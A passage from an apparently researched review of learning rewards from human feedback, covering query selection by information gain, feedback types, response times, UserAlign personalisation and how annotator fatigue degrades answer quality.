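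A simplified version of their toy example shows why. Suppose a person likes or dislikes one of four floor colours and is indifferent to the rest. That gives eight possibilities, all equally likely. There are 32 routes across the floor. For each colour, one route sticks to it and one avoids it, and the other 24 routes are unrelated to colour. The route that suits the person is worth 1, the opposite route for the same colour is worth −1, and the rest are worth 0.

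A person giving a demonstration chooses from all 32 routes, while a person making a comparison chooses between two, such as sticking to red and avoiding red. At a beta of 5, the demonstration gives 2.3 bits and the comparison gives 0.25, because three-quarters of the time the person doesn't care about red. At a beta of 0.5, someone giving a demonstration picks the route that suits them only 5% of the time and usually picks one that reveals nothing. The demonstration gives 0.012 bits, while the comparison gives 0.040 because it leaves out the uninformative routes.

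A system that assumes the wrong beta may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and may also misinterpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it. In the earlier example of two replies 2.2 units apart, a person with a beta of 1 picks the worse one 10% of the time. A system that assumes a beta of 3 gives that mistake only a 0.1% chance, so a single mistake is almost enough to make it reject the person's true preferences.

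The researchers also tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Estimating beta from a person's other answers improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the system could choose which type of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. However, the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are less reliable in general. Their model also ignored the time and mental effort each query takes, although Jeon and colleagues note that both would be easy to include.

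### Does language beat the one-bit limit?

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language feedback is more informative than comparisons, partly because a comparison gives at most one bit of information. A comment such as "the robot should move faster" also identifies what the person wants to change.

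The limit on comparisons is correct, but counting possible sentences greatly exaggerates the advantage of language. A choice among 1,000 equally likely comments could carry almost 10 bits. But if every comment asks for more or less of one of four features, the 1,000 comments express only eight different requests. "Go faster" and "speed up", for example, reveal the same thing about the reward. Each comment can therefore carry at most 3 bits about the reward. If the system also mistakes one comment in five for one of the other seven requests at random, 1.7 bits remain, which is still more than three times the 0.53 bits from a comparison that is 90% correct.

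The system also has to learn what comments mean. Hirota and colleagues first trained their system on pairs of robot trajectories with descriptions of how they differed, for example that one was faster. Someone has to supply these descriptions, so part of the work moves from the person using the robot to whoever prepares the training data.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning from language can be exponentially more efficient than learning from a reward signal under certain conditions. In one example, the learner has to find a hidden solution with several steps. With five steps and ten possibilities for each, there are 100,000 candidate solutions. The paper's measure of difficulty is then roughly proportional to 100,000 if the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, to 50 if it is told which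 step went wrong first, and to five if it is also told the correction. The learner can't learn from random text, however. The proof requires that it can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is not misleading on average.

This is strong evidence for the value of explanations, but the baseline gives much less information than a typical comparison. A "right or wrong" answer can give at most one bit, and on the first guess it gives only about 0.0002 bits because the answer is almost certainly "wrong". A well-chosen comparison, whose two answers are about equally likely, comes much closer to one bit.

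Whether language gives more information per minute than comparisons also depends on how long each takes. If someone watches a ten-second clip and spends another ten seconds commenting, 1.7 bits per comment is 5.1 bits per minute. That is more than the 1.3 bits per minute from comparing two ten-second clips, but less than the 8 bits per minute from comparisons that take four seconds each. In their user studies, Hirota and colleagues found language 11.3% more time-efficient than comparisons, a far smaller advantage than the number of possible sentences would suggest.

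## Choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer

How much the system learns from a comparison depends on which two outputs the person sees. Comparing two nearly identical outputs wastes the person's time, and so does comparing two when the system can already predict which one the person will prefer. Researchers designed active querying to avoid predictable answers, but some early methods did so by showing people pairs they could hardly tell apart.

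### The querying loop

Most of these methods describe an output by a list of numbers called features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights. The system repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, usually as a large sample in which plausible weights appear more often.
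2. It generates many candidate queries and scores each one for how useful the answer is likely to be.
3. It asks the query with the highest score.
4. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance those weights gave to the person's answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a robot carries cups, and the system assigns a 50% probability to the person wanting speed and 50% to the person wanting care. It shows a fast clip and a slow one, and the person picks the fast one. If someone who wants speed would pick it 80% of the time and someone who wants care would pick it 30% of the time, multiplying each rate by 50% gives 0.40 and 0.15. The probability that the person wants speed therefore rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%.

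Demonstrations can supply the starting distribution. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* recommends using demonstrations before choosing any comparisons, which lets the comparisons focus on what the demonstrations left unclear.

Finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable. Choosing one query at a time is feasible, but the query that looks best now may not belong to the best set of ten. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that this loses only a limited amount of information when the score is information gain. Choosing about 2.3 times as many queries as the best possible sequence has is enough to get at least 90% of its information. The proof assumes a finite list of candidate queries and ignores errors from using a sample of weights.

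### Volume removal

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a popular score called volume removal in 2017. The possible weights fill a space, and each answer rules out part of it. If people never made mistakes, the best query would rule out half the space whichever answer they gave.

Because people do make mistakes, an answer only makes some weights less probable. Volume removal therefore measures how much probability disappears in the fourth step, after the multiplication and before the rescaling. If the system expects the first option with probability p, that answer removes 1 − p of the total and the other answer removes p. The average is

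p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest, at one half, when p is 50%. But p can be 50% for two reasons. Half the possible weights may firmly predict the first option and half the second, so the answer is very informative. Or every set of weights may give both options equal chances because the two clips are the same. Then each set loses half its probability whatever the person answers, the rescaling restores it, and the system learns nothing.

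Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for the best query usually stops at a lower-scoring one, which may be more informative. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for active querying, reports that researchers had extended the method from pairs to choices among several trajectories before anyone found the flaw.

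Queries with nearly identical options also cause problems. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half and gets the top score, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues score queries by information gain instead, written as the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own expected uncertainty:

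information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

A query scores well when the system can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

The table scores four queries about the cup-carrying robot, with hurrying and taking care again equally likely.

| Query | First option chosen if the person wants speed | If the person wants care | System's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
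|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| D | 95% | 90% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The answers to queries A and B each have one bit of uncertainty, but A yields 0.71 bits of information and B yields none. Volume removal gives A, B and C the same score. D is easy for everybody to answer but yields almost no information, perhaps because one of the clips shows the robot dropping the cup. An easy query helps only if people with different preferences would answer it differently.

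The same calculation works for the robot's speed. Assume the owner's reward falls by one unit for every metre per second away from their preferred speed, and beta is 1. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second yields 0.007 bits of information, while a choice between 2 and 8 yields 0.76. Both split the range at 5, but the second gives about a hundred times as much information. Finding an informative query like the second takes about as much computation as finding a query by volume removal.

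### Tests with simulated users and with people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores on simulated users. They drew 100 random sets of weights for each of four tasks, which included driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. The system picked its queries from 500,000 candidates. It learned the weights faster with information gain in every task.

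The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on queries chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal, especially early on. But they made only slightly fewer mistakes than on randomly picked pairs, so much of the improvement in ease came from avoiding volume removal's bad queries. The simulated users also answered according to the same formula that the system used to predict their answers, so the queries it rated as easy were guaranteed to be easy for them.

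The researchers therefore ran a study with people. Fifteen took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 watched a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a mobile base. Each person first ranked the features by importance, then answered 15 queries from each method in random order without knowing which method had produced them. After every query, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

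People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, a difference that was statistically significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, they watched the behaviour that each method had learned and significantly preferred the one from information gain. (The researchers left the real robot out of this last comparison because computing its best movement would have taken too long.)

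This is good evidence that the queries the formula rates as easy are roughly the ones people find easy, although the groups were small and ranking the features beforehand probably made people's preferences clearer than usual. The study measured ease with a single rating, so it doesn't show how much the better queries reduced time or total workload.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which reports the same comparison of methods, letting simulated users answer "about equal" improved volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain. The volume-removal formula helps explain why, because it still scores two identical clips higher than a pair that every user could answer with certainty. With the settings in *Asking Easy Questions*, identical clips would get the answer "about equal" 46% of the time and each of the other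 answers 27% of the time. That gives a score of 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three answers, while the easy pair scores at most 0.50.

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by how much their reward models disagreed about them. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that pairs chosen this way often look identical to people. When collecting real human answers to train robots, the researchers let people skip difficult queries and included more randomly chosen pairs.

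Skipping avoids a noisy answer, but the person has already watched both clips. *DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people might need to skip by telling them what feature to look for and showing them pairs of robot behaviours that differed by varying amounts. People judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but they could tell every pair apart once the difference was large enough. When they saw a difference, they picked the right behaviour more than 80% of the time, even for similar pairs. A system that showed 20 of the most similar pairs would therefore get about eight usable answers.

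Choosing questions by information gain doesn't guarantee that they will be easy to answer. The method treats a question as easy when the two options differ greatly in reward, but the person also has to see the difference. Two movements that put very different strains on a motor can look the same on video. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of how people choose.

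### Prices and when to stop

Even a well-chosen query may not be worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a price c(Q), which can stand for the time it takes, how difficult it is to interpret or how many similar queries the person has already seen. The system then picks the query with the highest value of

information gain − c(Q)

It stops when no query's expected gain exceeds its price.

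Suppose that the effort of answering each query counts as 0.10 bits, that the system can ask query A repeatedly, and that the person's mistakes are independent. The first answer has an expected gain of 0.71 bits, so the system should ask. Whichever option the person picks, one hypothesis now has a 95% probability. A second answer has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, but this is still more than 0.10, so the system should ask again. If the second answer agrees with the first, a third has an expected gain of 0.01 bits and the system stops. If they disagree, the probabilities return to 50% each and the system should continue.

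Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system never benefits on average from asking a query that isn't worth the effort of answering to prepare for a better one. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of answers is worth at most the sum of what each would be worth on its own today. If every query takes more effort than its answer is worth today, any series of them will too, on average.

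The proof assumes that the effort each query takes stays the same over time and that the person's mistakes are independent given their preferences. If queries become easier as the person gets used to the task, the rule can stop too soon. If the person repeats the same misreading of a clip, later answers are less informative than the system calculates, and the rule can continue too long.

Penalizing queries for their viewing time can change which one the system asks. Suppose query A shows two 20-second clips and the person takes five seconds to decide, for a total of 45 seconds. A version with two four-second clips takes 13 seconds, but the difference is harder to see, and the probabilities are 80% and 20% instead of 95% and 5%. The shorter query's information gain is 0.28 bits.

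| Price | Query A: gain minus price | Short version: gain minus price | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 bits per query | 0.51 | 0.08 | Ask A |
| 0.010 bits per second | 0.26 | 0.15 | Ask A |
| 0.015 bits per second | 0.04 | 0.08 | Ask the short version |
| 0.025 bits per second | −0.41 | −0.05 | Stop |

The longer clips always score higher when every question carries the same penalty, but the shorter ones score higher when the penalty is charged by the second and exceeds about 0.014 bits per second.

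Dividing gain by time would instead rank the short version above query A, at 1.3 bits per minute against 0.95. Asking three short queries in place of query A would lose this advantage because their answers overlap. Together they take 39 seconds and yield 0.59 bits, less than three times the 0.28 bits from one. Query A takes 45 seconds but yields more in total and slightly more per second.

The theory doesn't determine how many bits of information a second of a person's time is worth, so someone has to decide. Bıyık and colleagues gave each question an effort penalty, which was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature, such as speed, on the grounds that people can interpret these more easily. They tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users so that the questions would end when learning had levelled off, then tested it on 100 other simulated users. The questions ended close to the best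 moment in all the tasks, but no real person took part in this test.

### Asking which pair is easier

A system can also let the person help choose the question. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang et al., 2025) proposes distinguishability queries, which show the person two pairs of trajectories. The person indicates which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair only.

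The first reply indicates how strong the person's preferences are. If the pair A and B is easier to judge than the pair C and D, the gap in reward between A and B is probably larger than the gap between C and D. An ordinary comparison shows only which option the person prefers, which is a problem when a system has to weigh a small chance of a very bad result against a large chance of a slightly better one.

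A distinguishability query requires the person to view four items, though. With ten-second clips and five seconds for each decision, it takes 50 seconds, as long as two separate comparisons of the same clips. Both approaches provide at most two bits of information, so any advantage has to come from the quality of the answers.

Suppose people judge one pair correctly 95% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and the system doesn't know which pair is easier. Two ordinary comparisons then yield 0.74 bits in total. If people recognise the easier pair 90% of the time, the distinguishability query yields 1.18 bits. If they recognise it only 75% of the time, the query yields 0.73 bits, slightly less than the ordinary comparisons. If the system could find two easy pairs by itself, comparing them in the ordinary way would yield 1.43 bits in the same 50 seconds.

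Viewing four items doesn't necessarily cancel out the effort saved, but the method makes most sense when the system can't predict which comparisons people will find easy and the items are quick to take in. Four images fit on a screen, but four long essays would require the person to remember two differences at once, which could take more effort than answering the hard comparison.

The available results don't settle whether people benefit. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, but their abstract doesn't specify whether people or simulated labellers answered the questions, and it presents the lower cognitive load as an expectation. The plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* claims more firmly that the questions are easier for people, but gives no measurements of effort.

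### Response time as a second answer

The time people take to choose also reveals how strong their preference is, and recording that time requires no extra effort from them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology to combine choices with response times.

In this model, a person first takes in the options, then accumulates evidence for one or the other until the total reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, u, while random noise pushes it back and forth. It starts at zero, and the person chooses the first option if it reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high threshold a and therefore takes longer but chooses more consistently. The model gives

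P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When u is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a beta of 2a. If each choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average choice is tanh(au), which leads to a simple relation:

average choice / average decision time = u / a

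With a threshold of 1, the numbers look like this:

| Difference in reward | Chooses the better option | Average choice | Average decision time | Choice divided by time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 seconds | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 seconds | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 seconds | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 seconds | 3 |

When the difference in preference grows from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, so a system would need hundreds of answers to detect the increase. The decision time falls by almost a third, which is much easier to detect. Response times therefore help most with strong preferences, for example when someone skips nearly every product in an online shop but skips some faster than others. They add little for weak preferences.

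The table also shows that near-ties take the longest to answer, so a system that seeks them out spends more time on each answer. The researchers tested this using three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant and simulated a system that had a fixed amount of that participant's time to find their favourite option. The system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used choices and response times together than when it used choices alone. A version that concentrated on near-ties did worse than both, partly because the system couldn't identify those pairs in advance.

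The learning test used answers generated by models fitted to people's choices and response times, so it shows what response times could add if people behave as the drift-diffusion model describes.

The method also assumes that taking in the options takes a constant, known time, which the system subtracts from the response time. Using the total response time instead made little difference in the simulations, but it could matter more for text, where one pair of replies may take ten times as long to read as another. A person's threshold can also change. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 while their preferences stay the same, a system that uses only choices will estimate preferences half as strong as before, while one that divides choices by times will estimate them twice as strong. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdwork, where people's attention varies.

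### Personalising a reply with a few comparisons

Many people who use a chatbot would answer five or ten comparisons at most. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, developed a method called UserAlign for this situation. It generates a pool of replies to the user's request, such as 20 dinner suggestions or 40 pictures of a video-game hero, and searches for the one the user likes best, without retraining the chatbot.

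A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and UserAlign keeps a set of all the weights on those numbers that might describe the user's preferences. It shows the user the reply that looks best so far beside the one that could outscore it by the most under any weights still in the set. After the user picks one, UserAlign discards all the weights that would score the other reply higher. It stops when no other reply could outscore the current best by more than a chosen margin.

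Discarding weights outright means assuming that every answer is correct. Pădurean and colleagues consider this realistic for short sessions in which people have clear preferences. Discarding weights makes the search much faster, but a single wrong click can eliminate the user's true preferences. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only 35%.

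The researchers first tested UserAlign on personas played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They measured how often the persona preferred the selected reply to the one the chatbot would have given without asking anything. For the dinner suggestions, UserAlign reached 100% after an average of 11 comparisons. Choosing pairs at random reached 89% after ten. A version of UserAlign that allowed for mistakes was at 85% and still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped it after 199 comparisons.

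UserAlign's advantage is smaller when it is compared with a simple knockout. If every answer is error-free, a knockout finds the best of 20 dinner suggestions in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 pictures in 39. UserAlign took 19 and 49 comparisons when it ran until no challenger could be better. It saves comparisons by stopping early and when the pool is large. With 1,000 dinner suggestions, a knockout would take 999 comparisons, but the personas preferred UserAlign's selection 91% of the time after ten.

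Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half played a persona and half followed their own tastes. Everyone answered a fixed number of comparisons, so the study didn't test the stopping rule. These are the results for people who followed their own tastes:

| Task | Comparisons | Reply picked at random | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
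| Dinner suggestions | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Dinner suggestions | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Pictures | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Pictures | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. Five comparisons of randomly chosen dinner suggestions raised the figure from 44% to 73%, and choosing the pairs well added another six points. After ten comparisons, UserAlign's advantage was nine points, with a standard error of about five, so it could be due to chance. For pictures, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. UserAlign's advantage was larger when people played a persona, at 11 points for food after ten comparisons and about nine for pictures after 20, perhaps because a written description made their choices more consistent.

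A session lasted 7.5 minutes on average, including the final evaluation. The researchers limited the number of comparisons to keep the mental effort manageable, but didn't measure it. UserAlign may spare people some reading when the current favourite stays on screen and only the other reply changes. But its later comparisons may be harder than random ones, because by then it has removed many of the replies that the person would reject at a glance.

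## How answers change as people tire

Most methods for choosing queries assume that a person answers the fiftieth query as carefully as the first. People usually get faster over a session, and their answers may or may not become less accurate as a result.

### Four reasons for faster answers

Practice makes people faster because, after a few comparisons, they know where the buttons are and which faults to look for. Their answers stay as good as before or improve.

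Boredom is a loss of interest. A bored person could still answer carefully, but their attention wanders.

Satisficing means settling for an answer that is good enough, for example by picking the longer of two essays after a glance at each. It can start at the first query, especially if people are paid per answer.

Fatigue builds up with effort. Unlike boredom, it should persist when the person moves to a different task that is just as demanding.

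Boredom, tiredness and shortcut-taking overlap, since bored or tired people are more likely to take shortcuts. Response times alone can't distinguish them, but measuring accuracy and the effect of an interruption might.

| Process | Accuracy as answers get faster | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Steady or rising | Nothing needed, and the speed should survive a break |
| Boredom | Falls, especially on repetitive queries | A different task, even a demanding one |
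| Satisficing | Falls where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | A bonus for accuracy |
| Fatigue | Falls, probably on hard queries first | Rest |

A good experiment would interrupt people partway through a session and randomly assign them to carry on, rest, switch to an equally demanding task or earn a bonus for accuracy. It would also randomise the order of the queries, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones.

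Researchers have more often recorded only speed. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people made 15 choices between pairs of posts in a content-moderation task. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first choice, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the last. The researchers attribute this to learning, which is a convincing explanation for the ten-second drop after the first choice, when nobody was tired yet, but a less convincing one for the slower decline afterwards. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers who judged whether statements were true spent less time and made fewer searches on later statements. They may have become better at searching or less willing to search.

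*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured both speed and agreement as three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of about 500 over ten weeks. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The biggest gain in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. Practice probably explains the early gain in speed, but not the later loss of agreement.

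Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, as they might if they were labelling without much thought. But the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The near-perfect agreement within a minute might mean that the students sometimes worked together, which would have inflated agreement in the early batches. Agreement did decline, but over weeks, and tiredness within a session may have had little to do with it.

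### One hundred video descriptions in half an hour

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) gave each participant 30 minutes in a single session to review up to 100 short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong. For example, a description with one error might say "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" when the video shows paper towels. Each participant used one of four methods to respond.

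| Input | Response | People analysed |
|---|---|---:|
| Yes/no | Answers "no" | 35 |
| Error selection | Marks "bags of books" as wrong | 31 |
| Error correction | Replaces "bags of books" with "paper towels" | 35 |
| Free text | Writes "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" | 35 |

To score the responses, the researchers split each description into parts such as the subject, action, object and place. A response earned a point for each part the person correctly kept, removed or corrected, and its score was the total divided by the number of parts. People who typed corrections or free text could score above 1 by adding accurate details. A yes/no answer scored 1 or 0.

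The researchers recruited 149 people and excluded 13 who averaged below 60%, leaving 136. Their main analysis covers only descriptions that contained errors, but they report that including the rest did not change the conclusions. They divided the session into quarters of 25 clips and adjusted response times for clip length and the number of parts in the description.

Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by error selection. The two inputs that required typing took longer, with no significant difference between them overall. People sped up with all four inputs, mostly between the first and second quarters. Average quality did not change significantly over the first three quarters, so the early gain in speed seems to come from practice.

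Quality then fell in the last quarter, with an effect size (d) of about 1.1 compared with each earlier quarter (0.8 is conventionally large). Free text had the highest quality of the four inputs over the whole session, but its quality fell much more between the first and last quarters (d = 2.03) and ended below that of error selection and error correction. People also kept getting faster at free text in the last quarter, when they were significantly quicker than people making corrections (d = 0.62).

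Practice doesn't easily explain why time and quality fell together. Boredom, satisficing and fatigue all could, but the experiment can't separate them because nobody took a break, switched tasks or rated how tired they felt. The participants were mostly students who received extra course credit and had no stake in the result, which makes boredom and satisficing especially plausible. Paid annotators whose employer checks their work might maintain quality for longer, or they might find shortcuts that pass the checks.

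The scoring also makes the decline hard to interpret. Suppose someone corrects the only error in a four-part description and adds one accurate detail, for a score of 1.25. If they later stop adding details but still correct every error, their score falls to 1 even though their answers are no less accurate. Fewer added details can't explain the whole decline, though, because free text ended below error selection, which can't score above 1.

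Comparisons between input types are less reliable than changes within one type, because the types are scored differently. Someone who overlooks the only error in a four-part description scores 0 with yes/no but 0.75 with error selection. Excluding people who averaged below 60% may also have removed some who gave up partway, which would hide part of the decline. Because of the time limit, people who worked slowly might not have reached the last quarter.

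### What the answers were worth to a model

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models that process video and text, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, to decide whether a description matched its video. They used 80 clips for training, 10 to monitor progress during training and 10 for the final test.

The researchers also tried to get the benefits of free text from the quicker inputs. They used the language model Llama 3 to rewrite each description and the person's feedback as a full sentence, then trained the models again on these sentences.

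| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, original feedback | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Free text gave the best results from original feedback on both models. Yes/no answers did well for how little time they took, matching error selection on one model and beating it on the other.

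Rewriting helped only when the person had already supplied the missing fact. Llama 3 could write an accurate sentence from the correction "paper towels", but when the response was only "no", it had to guess what the person had carried up the stairs and often produced something plausible but wrong. Training on these guesses reduced Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 65% to 26%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

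These rankings are tentative because the test set contained only ten clips. A figure such as 84% must average several judgements per clip, but ten clips cover very few situations, and one unusual clip can move a score by up to ten points. The prompts also included the person's feedback, so the accuracy figures partly measure how well each model interpreted that feedback. In the yes/no version, for example, the prompt stated that the person had answered "no" and then asked whether the description was accurate, so a model could do well by repeating the answer.

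The researchers compared inputs over the same number of clips rather than the same amount of human time, which favours slower inputs. They also didn't train separate models on feedback from the first and last quarters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the late decline in feedback quality would harm a system.

### Evidence from choice surveys

Transport and environmental economists have studied the same problem for decades. In a stated-choice survey, people make a series of choices between hypothetical options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. Researchers then estimate scale, which corresponds to beta and should fall if people get tired and make more mistakes.

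An influential 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that scale, which reflects how consistently people choose, fell over as many as 16 choices. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) analysed five surveys from several countries, with eight to 16 choices per person in random order, and found no clear downward trend in scale in any of them. In one group of 1,110 people in Atlanta, scale rose by 23% between the first and eighth choices, which would take someone who began at 90% consistency to 94%.

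Results from other surveys conflict. Hess and colleagues review several that found no change in consistency and others in which it rose over the first six to ten choices, then in some cases fell. Consistency also rose and then fell in an experiment with 96 choices. In another experiment, it declined among people who answered online but not among those who answered by mail.

The design of the 1994 survey may explain its unusual result. The survey repeatedly drew pairs from the same nine alternatives until the researchers could infer each person's full ranking, and Hess and colleagues suggest that this repetition may have tired or bored people. A preference learning system that sorts a fixed set of outputs similarly shows people the same outputs repeatedly.

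High consistency isn't always a sign of care, either. Among Danish non-commuters, scale appeared to fall by 65% between the first and second choices. Hess and colleagues traced this to a strong tendency to pick the left-hand option on the first choice, which made those answers easy to predict for a reason unrelated to care.

These surveys are good evidence that a dozen or so short choices usually don't tire people, and that the first few answers can be the worst. They don't show what happens over hundreds of comparisons, or when each option is an essay instead of a few numbers. Hess and colleagues also acknowledge that scale can't be used to distinguish fatigue from boredom.

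### Paid preference annotators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed paid preference annotators through ordinary working sessions and measured how their accuracy changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually don't record breaks, workload or time on task. Most public evidence about strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see disturbing material, and little of it covers ranking a chatbot's replies.

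The closest measurement is in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which gives hourly rates of "quality degradation" for three ways of comparing replies: 0.08 for a simple choice, 0.06 for a five-point scale and 0.03 for the paper's own method, which lets people express hesitation. Each group had only five annotators, so one or two careless people could account for the difference.

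*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a baseline for how consistently people judge chatbot replies. Ten people compared pairs of replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons.

If people compare the same two replies twice, pick the one they value more with probability p each time, and make independent mistakes, their two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, 68% agreement corresponds to a p of 80%. Even rested people contradict themselves, so a drop in agreement late in a session would have to be measured against that 68%.

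### What a longer session is worth

Without good measurements, a simple model can show what is at stake. Suppose beta halves every 50 queries, so that after n queries it is

β(n) = β(0) × 2^(−n/50)

where β(0) is beta at the start. With a starting beta of 1, this is the earlier drop from 90% to 75% consistency, spread over 50 queries. If each query shows a new pair 2.2 units apart, and either option is equally likely to be the better one, the answers carry this much information:

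| Queries answered | Consistency by then | Total information | Total if beta stayed at 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 83% | 10.8 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 50 | 75% | 17.3 bits | 26.6 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 22.7 bits | 53.2 bits |
| 200 | 53% | 24.6 bits | 106.4 bits |

The first 50 answers provide 17.3 bits, the next 50 provide 5.5, and the last 100 together provide less than 2. If people recovered fully between sessions, four sessions of 50 would provide 69 bits from the same 200 queries.

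The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues limits how many queries the system asks. In the earlier example, where a query is worth asking only if it is expected to yield at least 0.10 bits, the system should stop after 76 queries. It should stop sooner if each successive query is also more tiring to answer.

Late answers can make a system less accurate if it gives them the same weight as early ones. Suppose one fresh person judges a pair with 90% accuracy, and two tired people judge it with 63% accuracy. A majority vote among the three is right 82% of the time, which is worse than trusting the fresh person alone. If the system had each person's current beta, it would give the tired answers less weight, and including them would not lower its accuracy.

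The rate of decline in this model is invented, and the choice surveys suggest that beta may rise before it falls. The model also leaves out random clicks, which cause mistakes even on obvious pairs.

Obvious pairs can therefore help separate the two kinds of error. Suppose consistency on the 2.2-unit pairs has fallen from 90% to 75%. If beta has halved, the person should still choose correctly 95% of the time on a pair six units apart. If they are instead clicking at random on three queries in eight, they will choose correctly on that pair only 81% of the time.

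A falling beta represents extra noise, but a person's state may also change which answers they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk replace the reward r(A) with r(A | s), where s is the person's state during the query. They suggest that distressed annotators may favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. For illustration, they suppose that 20% of labels come from people in an altered state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. This would raise the overall preference for that kind of reply by three percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%.

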